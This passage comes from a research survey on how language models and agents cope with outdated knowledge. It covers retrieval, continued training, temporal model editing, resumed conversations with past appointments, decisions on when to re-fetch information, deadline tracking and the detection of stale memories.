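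Other studies help separate worse recall from worse prediction. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall, shows accuracy dropping and refusals rising for events from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. *FOReCAst* (2025), which tests prediction, found no systematic decline as events got further from the cutoff. Together, the results suggest that missing facts cause most of the fall in accuracy, although a model that predicts badly at every distance would also show no decline on *FOReCAst*.

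Dai and colleagues also tested whether retrieved articles would stop accuracy from falling over time. They gave models the five most relevant articles published before each event. Recent articles raised accuracy, but it still fell. Llama 3 sometimes scored lower with articles from before its cutoff than with none. Retrieval could not have prevented the fall completely in this test, because the articles stopped the day before the answer became known.

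The researchers therefore also supplied the article that contained the answer. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did slightly worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues conclude that an outdated model understands recent text less well. The later questions may also have been harder. Without articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 81% for 2020 to 74% for 2023, even though its training data ran to April 2024.

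These models are now old, and search has improved. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 88.1% over 12,600 answers to questions about emerging news. Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. On a similar test in 2022, the best systems with retrieval scored roughly 60%. Retrieval now seems to remove most of the drop in accuracy if someone has published the answer and the chatbot searches for it.

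### Putting current facts in the context

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for text related to the request and copies the best matches into the model's context. A developer can correct a fact by replacing a document, without changing the model's weights. The model has to process the added text with every request, which takes more computation.

The model may also fail to use what it reads. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 library changes from after December 2023 and asked 11 models to write a program using each changed function. When the models were given only a short note about the change, 74.64% of their programs adopted it at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason about the documentation or check their own work also helped.

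Outdated knowledge caused only some of these failures. Among the programs that didn't adopt the change, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the required function. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were also fairly weak, so current models would probably do better. Still, a model may not follow the right text even when it is in the context. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed a version-specific task although it could search the internet for the correct call.

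Retrieval can also supply facts that were true at a different time from the one in question. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tested this with facts that change, such as a user who prefers Boston and later prefers Seattle. They asked about the times before and after the change, and counted a pair of answers as correct only if both were right. A small model with four retrieved records got 9% of pairs right, mostly because it gave the new value for both times. When the software first discarded every record written after the date in question, the model got 88% right. The records were dated in both versions of the test, so the model needed help to use the dates.

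In the same test, putting the full history in the prompt took about 3,100 tokens per question, compared with about 150 for the four retrieved records.

### Continued training on recent text

A developer can also resume a model's pre-training with newer text, which changes weights throughout the model. This can teach it facts that nobody thought to put in a database, along with new vocabulary and the connections between events. It can probably also update which year the model's use of tense implies is the present. Evidence from OLMo2 suggests this, because its implied year shifted during pre-training.

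Continued training requires access to the weights and far more computing power than adding a document does. The developer also has to retest the model afterwards, because training on new text can erase older knowledge and skills. Developers often mix older text into the new training data to reduce this risk, but the model then keeps seeing outdated statements alongside current ones. The results for GPT-5.5 show that a model trained on text about a change may still know the old version better than the new one.

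Dai and colleagues found that supplying the articles did not fully stop the decline, so they recommend continued training. They didn't test whether that would solve the problem.

Siavoshian and colleagues tested a form of training that needs less compute. They left the original weights of a three-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on dated facts. They also gave the model the current time as a set of numbers. In one comparison, the adapters recalled about 97% of the stored facts but often failed to give the value that was valid at the time in question. In a stricter test, which used a time gap left out of training, they answered none of 62 before-and-after pairs correctly. The same model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt and all 62 with retrieval.

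The model had done much better on an earlier measurement. After training on 100 changes, it gave the new value a higher probability than the old one in 95% of questions about the time after the change. But that test used times from the training data and did not require the model to write the answer. To find out whether a refresh has worked, developers should therefore check the answers a model writes for dates it was not trained on.

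### Editing particular weights

Model editing aims to change one fact without retraining the whole model. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, president, Joe Biden). A common kind of method works in three steps:

1. It locates the layers where the model retrieves information about the subject.
2. It calculates a vector that would make the model produce the new object if it appeared in those layers.
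3. It changes the weights so that the subject leads to that vector.

An edit takes seconds and adds no text to later requests, but the damage from many edits can accumulate. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 1,000 edits with a well-known method called ROME, a version of Llama 3 answered almost none of the test questions correctly, including questions about facts it had known before.

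Even a single successful edit can go wrong if the method treats every change as the correction of a mistake. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, pointed out that editing methods did not distinguish "knowledge correction" from "knowledge updating", which correspond to belief revision and belief update. Suppose one model wrongly places Seattle's Space Needle in London, and another was trained before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Both need a new object for an old subject, but the right answers about the past differ:

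| Question about | After correcting the mistake | After recording the change |
|---|---|---|
| The fact today | The tower is in Seattle. | Trump is president. |
| The fact in 2023 | The tower was in Seattle. | Biden was president. |
| Something that depends on it today | Visitors to the tower are in the United States. | Trump commands the armed forces. |
| Something that depended on it in 2023 | Visitors to the tower were in the United States. | Biden commanded the armed forces. |

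Replacing the old name everywhere works for the tower, but for the presidency it makes the model answer that Trump was president in 2023. It may also make the model attribute Biden's decisions from that year to Trump. Yin and colleagues measured the first of these errors in an older model, GPT-J, using facts it had already learned. After an edit with ROME, the model correctly answered 99.99% of dated questions about the new fact, but only 2.41% of those about the old one.

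Adding dates makes the difference explicit. A correction removes the false fact for every date. An update gives the old fact an end date and adds a new one:

(United States, president, Biden, 2021–2025)
(United States, president, Trump, 2025–present)

A request with only the new name doesn't show which of these operations the developer wants. An update also requires the date of the change, which a developer or agent may not know.

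### Why edits overwrite the past

Huang and colleagues traced how Llama 3 answers questions that specify a date. They added noise to parts of the prompt, then restored the model's internal values one at a time to see which recovered the right answer. Early layers retrieved information about the subject in nearly the same way whatever the year, and the date affected the answer mainly in later layers. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) reports a related finding that amplifying certain attention heads, the components that move information between words, changed a model's answers about particular years.

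Editing methods usually change the early layers. If k is the vector that enters such a layer and ΔW is the change in its weights, the edit adds ΔW k to the layer's output. For questions about today and about 2023,

‖ΔW k_today − ΔW k_2023‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖k_today − k_2023‖.

The two vectors are almost the same, so the edit has almost the same effect on both questions. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit, which is slightly too strong. They report a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, and at 0.97 two vectors of equal length still differ by about a quarter of that length. An edit could in principle use that difference, but it would be difficult.

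Their method, PRISM Edit, instead looks for one vector that the later layers can turn into either answer, depending on the date. For the presidency, it would minimise

An outdated fact in a language model, such as who is president of the United States, can be updated by training the model to minimize −log P(Trump | a date after the change) − 2 log P(Biden | a date before it) − 2 log P(Trump | no date) + a penalty for side effects. This trains the model to answer "Trump" when the date is after the change or no date is given, and to keep answering "Biden" when the date is before it, while limiting unintended changes to the model.

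Yin and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 real changes, most of them new employers or office-holders. Their own method, METO, edits both the old and the new fact into the model with their dates. For the methods that ignore time, they entered the two facts as separate edits.

| Method | New fact, with a date | Old fact, with a date | Both | New fact, no date | Seconds per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
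| No edit | 9.5% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 9.2% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.8% | 11.4% | 4.0% | 10.7% | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% | 14.9% | 11.7 |
| METO | 30.5% | 39.7% | 13.1% | 20.4% | 28.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% | 34.1% | 15.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 5.4 |

PRISM Edit is clearly the best of these, but it still gets at least one of the two dated answers wrong in more than 60% of cases. The unedited model knew the old fact in only 15.7% of cases, so the methods had to teach it most of the old facts as well as the new ones. The second column therefore mainly measures how well they did this, rather than how well they preserved what the model already knew. Huang and colleagues tested only one old and one new value per fact, whereas an office may have had dozens of holders. The new answer to undated questions will also become outdated at the next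 change.

### Which problems of belief revision remain?

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argued that model editing is a form of belief revision and inherits its difficulties, and they listed twelve open problems. Researchers have since made progress on some of the practical ones. Hase and colleagues objected that studies compared methods without considering how much computing each one used, and Huang and colleagues now report editing times alongside accuracy. Hase and colleagues also suggested testing edits on facts that changed after a model's training, and Huang and colleagues' dataset contains 22,708 changes dated from January 2023 onwards.

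The problem of missing context is only partly solved. Hase and colleagues noted that an edit request usually contains a statement without its source or any evidence for it. PRISM Edit adds dates but still assumes that the new fact is true, so it can't help an agent decide whether to believe a message that Malik approves payments.

Researchers also lack a good way to carry an edit over to related beliefs. Hase and colleagues trained a language model on invented facts with known connections, such as a link between where people studied and what they do for a living. After an edit, they compared the model's probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The edits spread poorly to related facts, and the two sets of probabilities consistently differed. The invented facts had no dates, so the experiment tested how well a model corrects a mistake. Recording a change is harder, because the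 model must also work out which related facts changed too. When the US president changed in January 2025, for example, the vice-president also changed, but Biden's birthplace did not.

*Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) offers a partial solution that doesn't change the model's weights. It stores each change outside the model with a start and an end date, and the model breaks a question into steps that it can look up separately. To answer "Where was the US president of 2023 born?", it would first find who was president in 2023 and then look up that person's birthplace. This works when the answer follows from stored facts. If someone has recorded the new president but not the new vice-president, the model will still give the old vice-president's name.

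## What do agents do when a conversation resumes after weeks?

An agent can give outdated advice even if every fact in its notes is correct. For example, Mary might return on 5 June to a conversation about a check-up she booked for 6 May. Su and colleagues tested whether agents detect that such a date has passed and stop helping the user prepare. Most of the models found out the current date but often didn't use it in their advice.

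### A test in which only the date changes

Each test begins with a conversation on 1 March 2026 about an event the user has booked, such as a health check, a visa interview or a thesis defence. The agent's notes contain the booking, instructions for preparing, an unrelated invitation for another date, and the user's plan to rest that night and try again the next day. The user later returns and asks how to plan the evening, given what the agent already knows. The researchers keep the notes and the question the same but set a simulated clock to 15 days or one day before the event, or to 30 or 120 days after it.

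They supplied the time in five ways and collected 940 answers:

| Condition | How the agent can learn the time | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clock available | The agent can call a clock tool, but the message doesn't give the date. | 210 |
| Date in the message | The user's message includes the current date and time. | 210 |
| Clock already read | The transcript contains a completed clock call and its result. | 190 |
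| Dates compared | A note gives today's date, the event's date and whether the event's date has passed. | 190 |
| User names a date | The user asks for advice as of a particular date. | 140 |

Five models gave the answers, and four of them also show their reasoning. An automated judge decided whether each answer treated the event as upcoming. A second judge, from a different family of models, agreed with the first in 366 of the 379 cases that both could decide.

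The models could mostly compare dates when asked to do only that. On 70 simple date questions, the four reasoning models each got at least 69 right. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, got 57 right and failed 13 of the 14 questions that required recognising a past date.

### Agents check the date and then ignore it

The four reasoning models called the clock in 157 of 168 answers when the message gave no date, but in only 30 of 168 when it did, so they evidently detected when they needed the date. One day before the event, every answer the judge could label treated it as upcoming, which was correct. After the event's date, answers still treated it as upcoming in 42 of the 92 cases where the agent had checked the clock and in 31 of the 32 where it hadn't.

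The models differed greatly. The table covers answers given after the event's date. In every column except the fourth, the agent had to check the clock itself. The totals vary because the judge couldn't label every answer.

| Model | Checked the clock | Checked, but treated the event as upcoming | Reasoning noted the date had passed, but the answer ignored it | Acceptable advice after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
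| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 84 | 18 of 20 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 87 | 17 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 | 58 of 87 | 3 of 23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 | 53 of 88 | 3 of 23 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | – | – | – |

The fourth column also includes answers from the conditions that put the date in the message or supplied a clock reading. In 342 of these 346 answers, the reasoning noted that the event's date had passed, but 116 answers still treated the event as upcoming. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the date 5 June from the clock and reasoned that the 6 May health check was a month ago. It then told the user to write down the appointment time, check the clinic's location, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. Sixteen answers in the study stated that the date had passed and still recommended preparing.

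The contrast between the two DeepSeek versions shows that the error isn't inherent in language models. It also means the overall rate of 42 in 92 depends heavily on which five models the researchers chose, and none of them comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A single answer is also an unreliable guide, because when Su and colleagues repeated 48 of the test cases, the judge's label stayed the same across all repeats in only 35.

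### Letting software compare the dates

Giving agents the current date made them less likely to treat a past event as upcoming, but only telling them whether the event's date had passed eliminated the error. Each comparison paired answers from the same model about the same event after the same delay. Including the date in the message reduced the number of answers with this error from 71 to 28 in 118 pairs. Supplying a completed clock reading reduced it from 73 to 32 in 124 pairs, and stating whether the event's date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs.

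The models seem to have failed for different reasons. Supplying the clock reading reduced qwen3-vl-plus's errors from 25 to 0 in 26 pairs, so it had failed mainly because it never checked the clock. The same reading reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors only from 21 to 19 in 25 pairs, because that model had nearly always checked the clock already.

The models also did well when the user asked for advice as of a named date. All 70 answers treated the event as upcoming when the date was 15 days before it, and none of the 69 labelled answers did when the date was 30 days after it. The date was part of the task, so the models were unlikely to treat it as background.

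Comparing dates doesn't show whether an event took place. Mary may have missed or moved her check-up, so an agent that congratulates her on finishing it may be as wrong as one that tells her to fast for it. In the condition that supplied the date comparison, 102 of 189 answers (54%) contained wording associated with a completed event. This count came from a word search that also picked up hedged phrases, so the share of answers that assumed attendance is probably lower.

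Judging the advice was less clear-cut than judging whether the agent treated the event as upcoming. The automated judge rejected all 41 answers that treated it as upcoming and accepted 41 of the other 47. It rejected the remaining six because they only asked which event the user meant and gave no advice for the evening, but asking could well be the best first step for a resumed agent with no record of what happened.

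### Why would an agent revive an expired plan?

The agents did no better after a pause of 120 days than after 30, although a longer pause should make it more obvious that an appointment is over. When the transcript contained a clock reading, they did worse after the longer pause, and the number of answers that treated the event as upcoming rose from 18 to 30 in 93 matched pairs. When the message included the date, the number rose from 11 to 19 in 62 pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent had to check the clock itself, the number hardly changed (34 and 35 of 55).

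Su and colleagues offer three explanations for the error. The agent may interpret "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes relative to the present instead of the day the notes were written. Its training to be helpful may also steer it toward the preparation checklist, which is the most concrete help in the notes. Or it may call the clock out of routine and then write the answer as a continuation of the old conversation.

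The health-check answer fits the first explanation well, since it repeated the March plan to rest and try again tomorrow. But misreading "tonight" would cause the same error after 30 days as after 120, so it doesn't explain why one condition got worse. The experiments don't separate the three causes. Deleting the line about resting tonight from the notes would be a simple test of how much it contributes.

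That line may make the test harder than ordinary use, because the user asks about tonight and the notes contain a plan for "tonight". All the conversations are synthetic, are in Chinese and end with the same question. The test is easier than real work in other respects, because the software always finds the right notes and each booking has a clear date. The results are good evidence that an agent can have the date and fail to use it, but they don't show how often this happens to real users.

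### When should an agent look something up again?

Most of what an agent looks up comes with no expiry date. When a user asks again about a train delay or a baggage allowance, the agent has to decide whether its earlier result is still good enough. Cheng and colleagues built the TicToc dataset to test this decision. It covers 76 scenarios, of which 29 change slowly, 25 change from time to time and 22 can change within seconds or minutes.

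The researchers generated 1,864 conversations and gave each one three delays before the user's last question. The delays averaged three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing information, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the fastest-changing. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 cases that had a clear preference, so the test leaves out the cases people found difficult.

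An agent can wrongly trust a three-hour-old auction price, or needlessly check an airline's baggage policy again after three minutes. The score gives both kinds of case equal weight:

score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases in which the agent called a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it didn't).

An agent that always calls a tool scores 50%, the same as guessing, because it gets every "look again" case right and every "answer directly" case wrong. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without time stamps, and none scored above 65% with a time stamp on every message.

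Time stamps should have made agents call tools more often in the first kind of case and less often in the second, but they made most models call tools more often in both. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the delay was about the same, which suggests that they partly judged the age of information by the number of messages.

Stating the delay directly, for example as "2 minutes passed", didn't help most models, and the rest gained at most four percentage points. The ready-made comparison succeeded in the appointment test, where knowing that 6 May has passed settles whether to prepare for an appointment on that day. An agent told that three hours have passed still has to judge how quickly prices change before it can decide whether to check one.

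The models' reasoning suggests that they often didn't consider time. Six Qwen3 models mentioned a time stamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts and used any time-related word in at most 16%. By contrast, the models in the appointment test nearly always noted that the date had passed. Those models were newer, and a question about "tonight" draws more attention to the date than a repeated request for a price does. Some small models in TicToc also called a tool after their reasoning had favoured answering directly. This happened in 61% of the unnecessary tool calls made by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but in fewer than 8% of those made by the three largest Qwen3 models.

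Human preference is a sensible standard for an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the old information had become wrong. *ChurnBench* (2026) is stricter and counts an answer as a "freshness error" only if it is wrong now but was right when the agent retrieved the facts. An agent that reuses a three-hour-old price makes no error if the price is still the same, although TicToc's annotators might still have wanted it to check.

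### Prompts and further training

In TicToc, a reminder to "be aware of the time elapsed" had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to look again substantially helped two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026, but o3 and o4-mini came out in 2025, so current models may follow such rules better.

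Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five small models, with at most eight billion parameters each, on pairs of responses, a tool call and a direct answer, labeled with the one annotators preferred. The method trained the models to favor the preferred response more strongly where the annotators had agreed more strongly. All five models improved greatly on 26 scenarios left out of the training, so they had learned more than the right answers for particular tools.

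In *TIME*, Das (2026) trained models to react to gaps in a conversation as well as to deadlines and changes of topic. The training data included time-stamped messages and "ticks", which contain only a time and represent silence. The models also learned to reason briefly in the middle of an answer when the conversation called for it. Das then tested whether they recognised that earlier assumptions might be out of date after a gap. Four Qwen3 models scored 0–5% before training and 57–65% afterwards.

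The improvement is large, but the test contains only 11 scenarios about gaps, and Das developed it together with the training method. The training also lowered the largest model's score for using time zones to 82%, from 93% for the original model reasoning in its usual way. Nobody has tested these trained models on the appointment task, where noticing the date was usually not the problem.

### Deadlines during a conversation

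An agent may also need to track time while it is working. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain that this differs from measuring a pause because a model can roughly judge how much time has passed from the length of the text it is writing. They asked six older open models which of two replies had taken longer to generate, without giving any times, and the models were right in 67% to 92% of cases.

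An agent may still fail to use such an estimate. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. The agents knew this rule, so they could have estimated the elapsed time from the text. An average negotiation was about 627 words long, which is about 250 seconds of simulated speech.

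When two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When every message also gave the remaining seconds, they reached one in 32%. The offers were about equally generous in both cases, but the agents accepted them much more often with the updates. The same model reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so it clearly could negotiate.

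Agents reached even more deals when each message carried a reminder to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching than when it carried a countdown, although the reminder didn't say how much time was left. As in the appointment test, an agent with the right number still had to decide what to do about it, and the reminder helped by telling it to act urgently. But such a reminder would mislead agents if software attached it when plenty of time remained.

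In May 2026 the researchers also asked agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Time limit given once | Agent tracks time itself | Remaining time in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 14 | 35 |

Tracking time helped two models and slightly hurt the third. Repeating the original limit in every message, without the remaining time, raised GPT-4.1's rate from 40% to 47%, while a countdown raised it to 68% in the same round of tests. The countdown therefore did more than remind the agents that a deadline existed.

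Across a wider set of models, only five of ten configurations improved by a statistically significant amount with the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without it, so the test reveals little about that model's sense of time. When told the limit only once, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a deal in 31% of negotiations with reasoning turned off and in none with it turned on, because it spent most of the available time reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test human negotiators, so it isn't clear how well people would do if they were told the limit only once and had no clock.

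### Feeding elapsed time directly into the model

Text is not the only way to give a model the time. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian and colleagues fed the number of elapsed seconds into the model's internal calculations, where a user can't read or overwrite it. They converted the elapsed time τ into 31 numbers: the sine and cosine of τ at 15 time scales, from two seconds to a week, and log(1 + τ). At each of 35 points in the model, these numbers then adjusted the vector h that represents the text:

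h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β).

Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. The model calculates γ and β from the 31 time values, and α controls how strongly they affect the text. The researchers trained these parts and a set of additional weights, which together make up 0.3% of the model. They left the original weights unchanged.

The model had to choose one of four actions in situations where the right choice depended on both the description and the elapsed time τ. For example, it should reuse a saved copy that is valid for T seconds if τ < T, and refresh it otherwise. If a deadline was D seconds away at the start and the work takes R seconds, the model can still finish if D − τ ≥ R. Other situations combined several such rules.

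| Method | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| The rules written as ordinary code | 100% |
| Model trained with the elapsed time in the text | 99% |
| Model trained with the elapsed time as internal numbers | 93% |
| The same model with its internal time set to zero | 55% |
| The same model with the elapsed time from another example | 33% |
| Untrained model with the elapsed time in the text | 37% |
| Untrained model without the elapsed time | 37% |

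The untrained model gained nothing from reading the elapsed time, which shows that a model given this information may not use it. The model was small and older, with three billion parameters, so a current one would probably do better. After training, writing the time in the text worked slightly better than the internal signal.

A forged date in a message can't easily override the internal signal. When the text and the signal disagreed, the model chose the action that fitted the signal in 91% of cases. But it also followed a wrong signal about nine times out of ten when the researchers swapped in the time from another example and that time called for a different one of the four actions. An agent built this way would act on a faulty clock without warning anyone that the text gave a different time.

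The training also transferred poorly to usage quotas that appeared alone. Training included quotas only in combination with other rules, and the model chose correctly in 51% of cases where a quota was the only rule. It often kept waiting after the quota had reset. For simple checks like these, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code, which is easier to inspect and more reliable. Code can also compare Mary's appointment date with today's date and pass the result to the agent, which then only has to ask her how the appointment went or whether she moved it.

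## Can agents tell when their memories have expired?

Software can tell that an appointment has passed because the appointment has a date, but a memory such as "the user cycles to work" has no such date. If the user later mentions an injury but not cycling, the agent has to infer from the injury that the old memory no longer holds.

### Conflicts that nobody points out

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict and distinguishes two kinds. In a co-referential conflict, both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities at an apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines a different one. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg playing basketball, and the agent has to infer that they have stopped cycling.

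The *STALE* benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, half of each kind. Language models wrote them, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each pair of statements is part of a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, and the other conversations are unrelated to the conflict. Three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all, test different abilities:

- **Noticing the change.** The question asks directly whether the user still cycles to work.
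- **Resisting the old premise.** The question takes the old state for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides a bike every day.
- **Acting on the change.** The user asks for a commute plan for the week and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for co-referential conflicts and then for propagated conflicts. LightMem and Zep are memory systems that store and retrieve notes for a model, here GPT-4o-mini.

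| Model or memory system | Notices the change | Resists the old premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
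| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |

The plain models failed even though both statements were in their context. Even a model that noticed a change when asked directly often accepted the premise of a question that ignored it. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The second test may be a little harsh. The question comes last, so a model could take "the user rides a bike every day" as the most recent information. But a careful agent would at least mention the broken leg before writing a maintenance plan.

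Some of the propagated conflicts are also based on weak evidence. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, although the user could be travelling. A cautious model can still pass the first test, because it only has to recognise that the old information may be out of date, but a vague answer fails the third test.

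### Why the old memory comes back first

An agent with a large store of memories can't read all of them for every request, so software retrieves the ones most similar to the request. The software usually turns the request and each memory into vectors, then ranks the memories by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the request's. This ranking doesn't account for whether a memory is still true. For a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, it would place a memory about cycling to work above one about a broken leg, even if the injury has stopped the user from cycling.

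In the first two *STALE* tests, where the question mentions the old state, LightMem ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% and 84.5% of cases and the new evidence first in 5.2% and 7.5%. In the third test, where the question doesn't mention the old state, it ranked the old evidence first in 25.5% of cases and the new evidence first in 20.2%. Better ranking would not be enough. The new evidence was among the top 20 results in 77.5% of the questions with an outdated premise, and the system still got 99% of those questions wrong.

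Similarity search doesn't favour the current record even when the old and current records concern the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. The records for the two teams match the question "Which team does he ride for now?" about equally well. In a test with 468 facts that had changed, similarity search returned an outdated record first 53% of the time.

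Sorting the two best matches by date put the current record first in 92.5% of cases, but it lowered one model's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%, because the old record was still in the context and the model had no dates to go by. Reversing the order of the retrieved records turned the loss into a gain. When Murshed showed the year beside each record, both tested models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, with or without the sorting. Developers should therefore show agents the date of each memory, which takes almost no effort. This works when a newer record replaces an older one about the same fact, but an agent can't learn from the date of a broken leg that the injury affects cycling.

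### Two dates for each record

A record may need two kinds of date: when the fact held, and when the agent had the record. Database designers call such records bitemporal. Suppose a user tells an agent on 3 February that they live in Seattle, moves to Portland on 1 May, and mentions the move on 20 May. The agent would then store:

| Record | When the fact held | When the agent relied on this record |
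|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Seattle. | From 3 February or earlier, with no known end | 3 February to 20 May |
| The user lived in Seattle. | From 3 February or earlier until 1 May | Since 20 May |
| The user lives in Portland. | Since 1 May | Since 20 May |

If someone asks where the user lived on 10 May, the agent can answer "Portland". If someone asks why it recommended a Seattle restaurant that day, it can explain that it didn't learn of the move until ten days later. With only one date per record, it could not reliably answer both questions.

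The two dates also let the agent distinguish belief revision from belief update. If the user had never lived in Seattle, the agent would not write the second record.

Zep keeps bitemporal records using software called Graphiti. When Murshed tested Graphiti on 150 changed facts, it correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced records as no longer valid, but its default search did not use those marks. The current record ranked first for only 34.7% of questions. When the search ranked valid records first, that figure rose to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

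An agent that dates its records still has to find the one that needs an end date. Graphiti closes an old record when a new one contradicts it, but "the user broke a leg" doesn't contradict "the user cycles to work". This may be one reason Zep scored low on *STALE*, although GPT-4o-mini also did badly without Zep.

### Recording the reasons for a belief

An agent could find the affected memories more easily if it had recorded what each one depends on. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores every belief with its justifications. In its simplest form, a justification is a list of premises that together support the belief. The program labels a belief "in" if all the premises of at least one justification are in, and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the program relabels the beliefs that relied on it, then the beliefs that relied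 on those, and so on. A belief with a second, independent justification stays in, but two beliefs can't keep each other in by circular support. (In 1986 Johan de Kleer developed a version that records the sets of assumptions behind each belief, so that a program can consider several possibilities at once.)

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to memories written in ordinary language. Their system, also called PACMI, gives each memory one of four states instead of two. One of their examples concerns a hotel that turns out to have no rooms left on 10 January. With details filled in for illustration, the agent's memories might be:

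| Memory | What it rests on | State after the news |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hotel X has rooms on 10 January. | The hotel's website | Superseded |
| B. Hotel X is the best choice for the trip. | A | Needs verification |
| C. The plan is to book Hotel X. | B | Historical only |
| D. Hotel X has a family room with a view. | The hotel's website | Active |

A language model compares the news with each memory and classifies the news as an update to A, so PACMI marks A as superseded. PACMI then follows the links from A. It marks B as needing verification because A supports B, and it marks plan C as historical only because the agent used B to make C. The agent keeps C mainly for questions about the past. D resembles A in wording, but no link leads from A to D, so D stays active. A method that withdrew every memory similar to A might have withdrawn D too.

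This is the right result if the hotel filled up after the agent checked. If the website was wrong about the rooms from the start, D is also in doubt because it came from the same source. An agent that records its sources can trace that connection too.

In a test with 300 questions, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers and the best competing method gave 29. However, the test is weak evidence that following links helps. Wang and colleagues supplied the links, which a real agent would have to find, and each case had only six earlier memories. Without link-following, PACMI gave 11 wrong answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Checking questions for outdated premises helped much more. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions with such premises rose from 3 to 50.

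Recorded reasons made a much larger difference in a simulation reported in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one simulated history, an agent verifies a software library. The library passes because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key is no longer valid, and six sessions after that, asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's record that the library passed is accurate, but the library would now fail.

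An agent whose memory held only separate facts published 62% of the items that failed because of something they depended on. The researchers' system, Tether, stores the exact versions that each successful check relied on and treats the check as unsettled as soon as any of them fails. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of such items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that rechecked everything.

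Tether works well because an agent usually has the reasons for a conclusion in its context when it reaches it. When users stated the dependencies in a different session from the check, the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the failing items.

### Working out what a change affects

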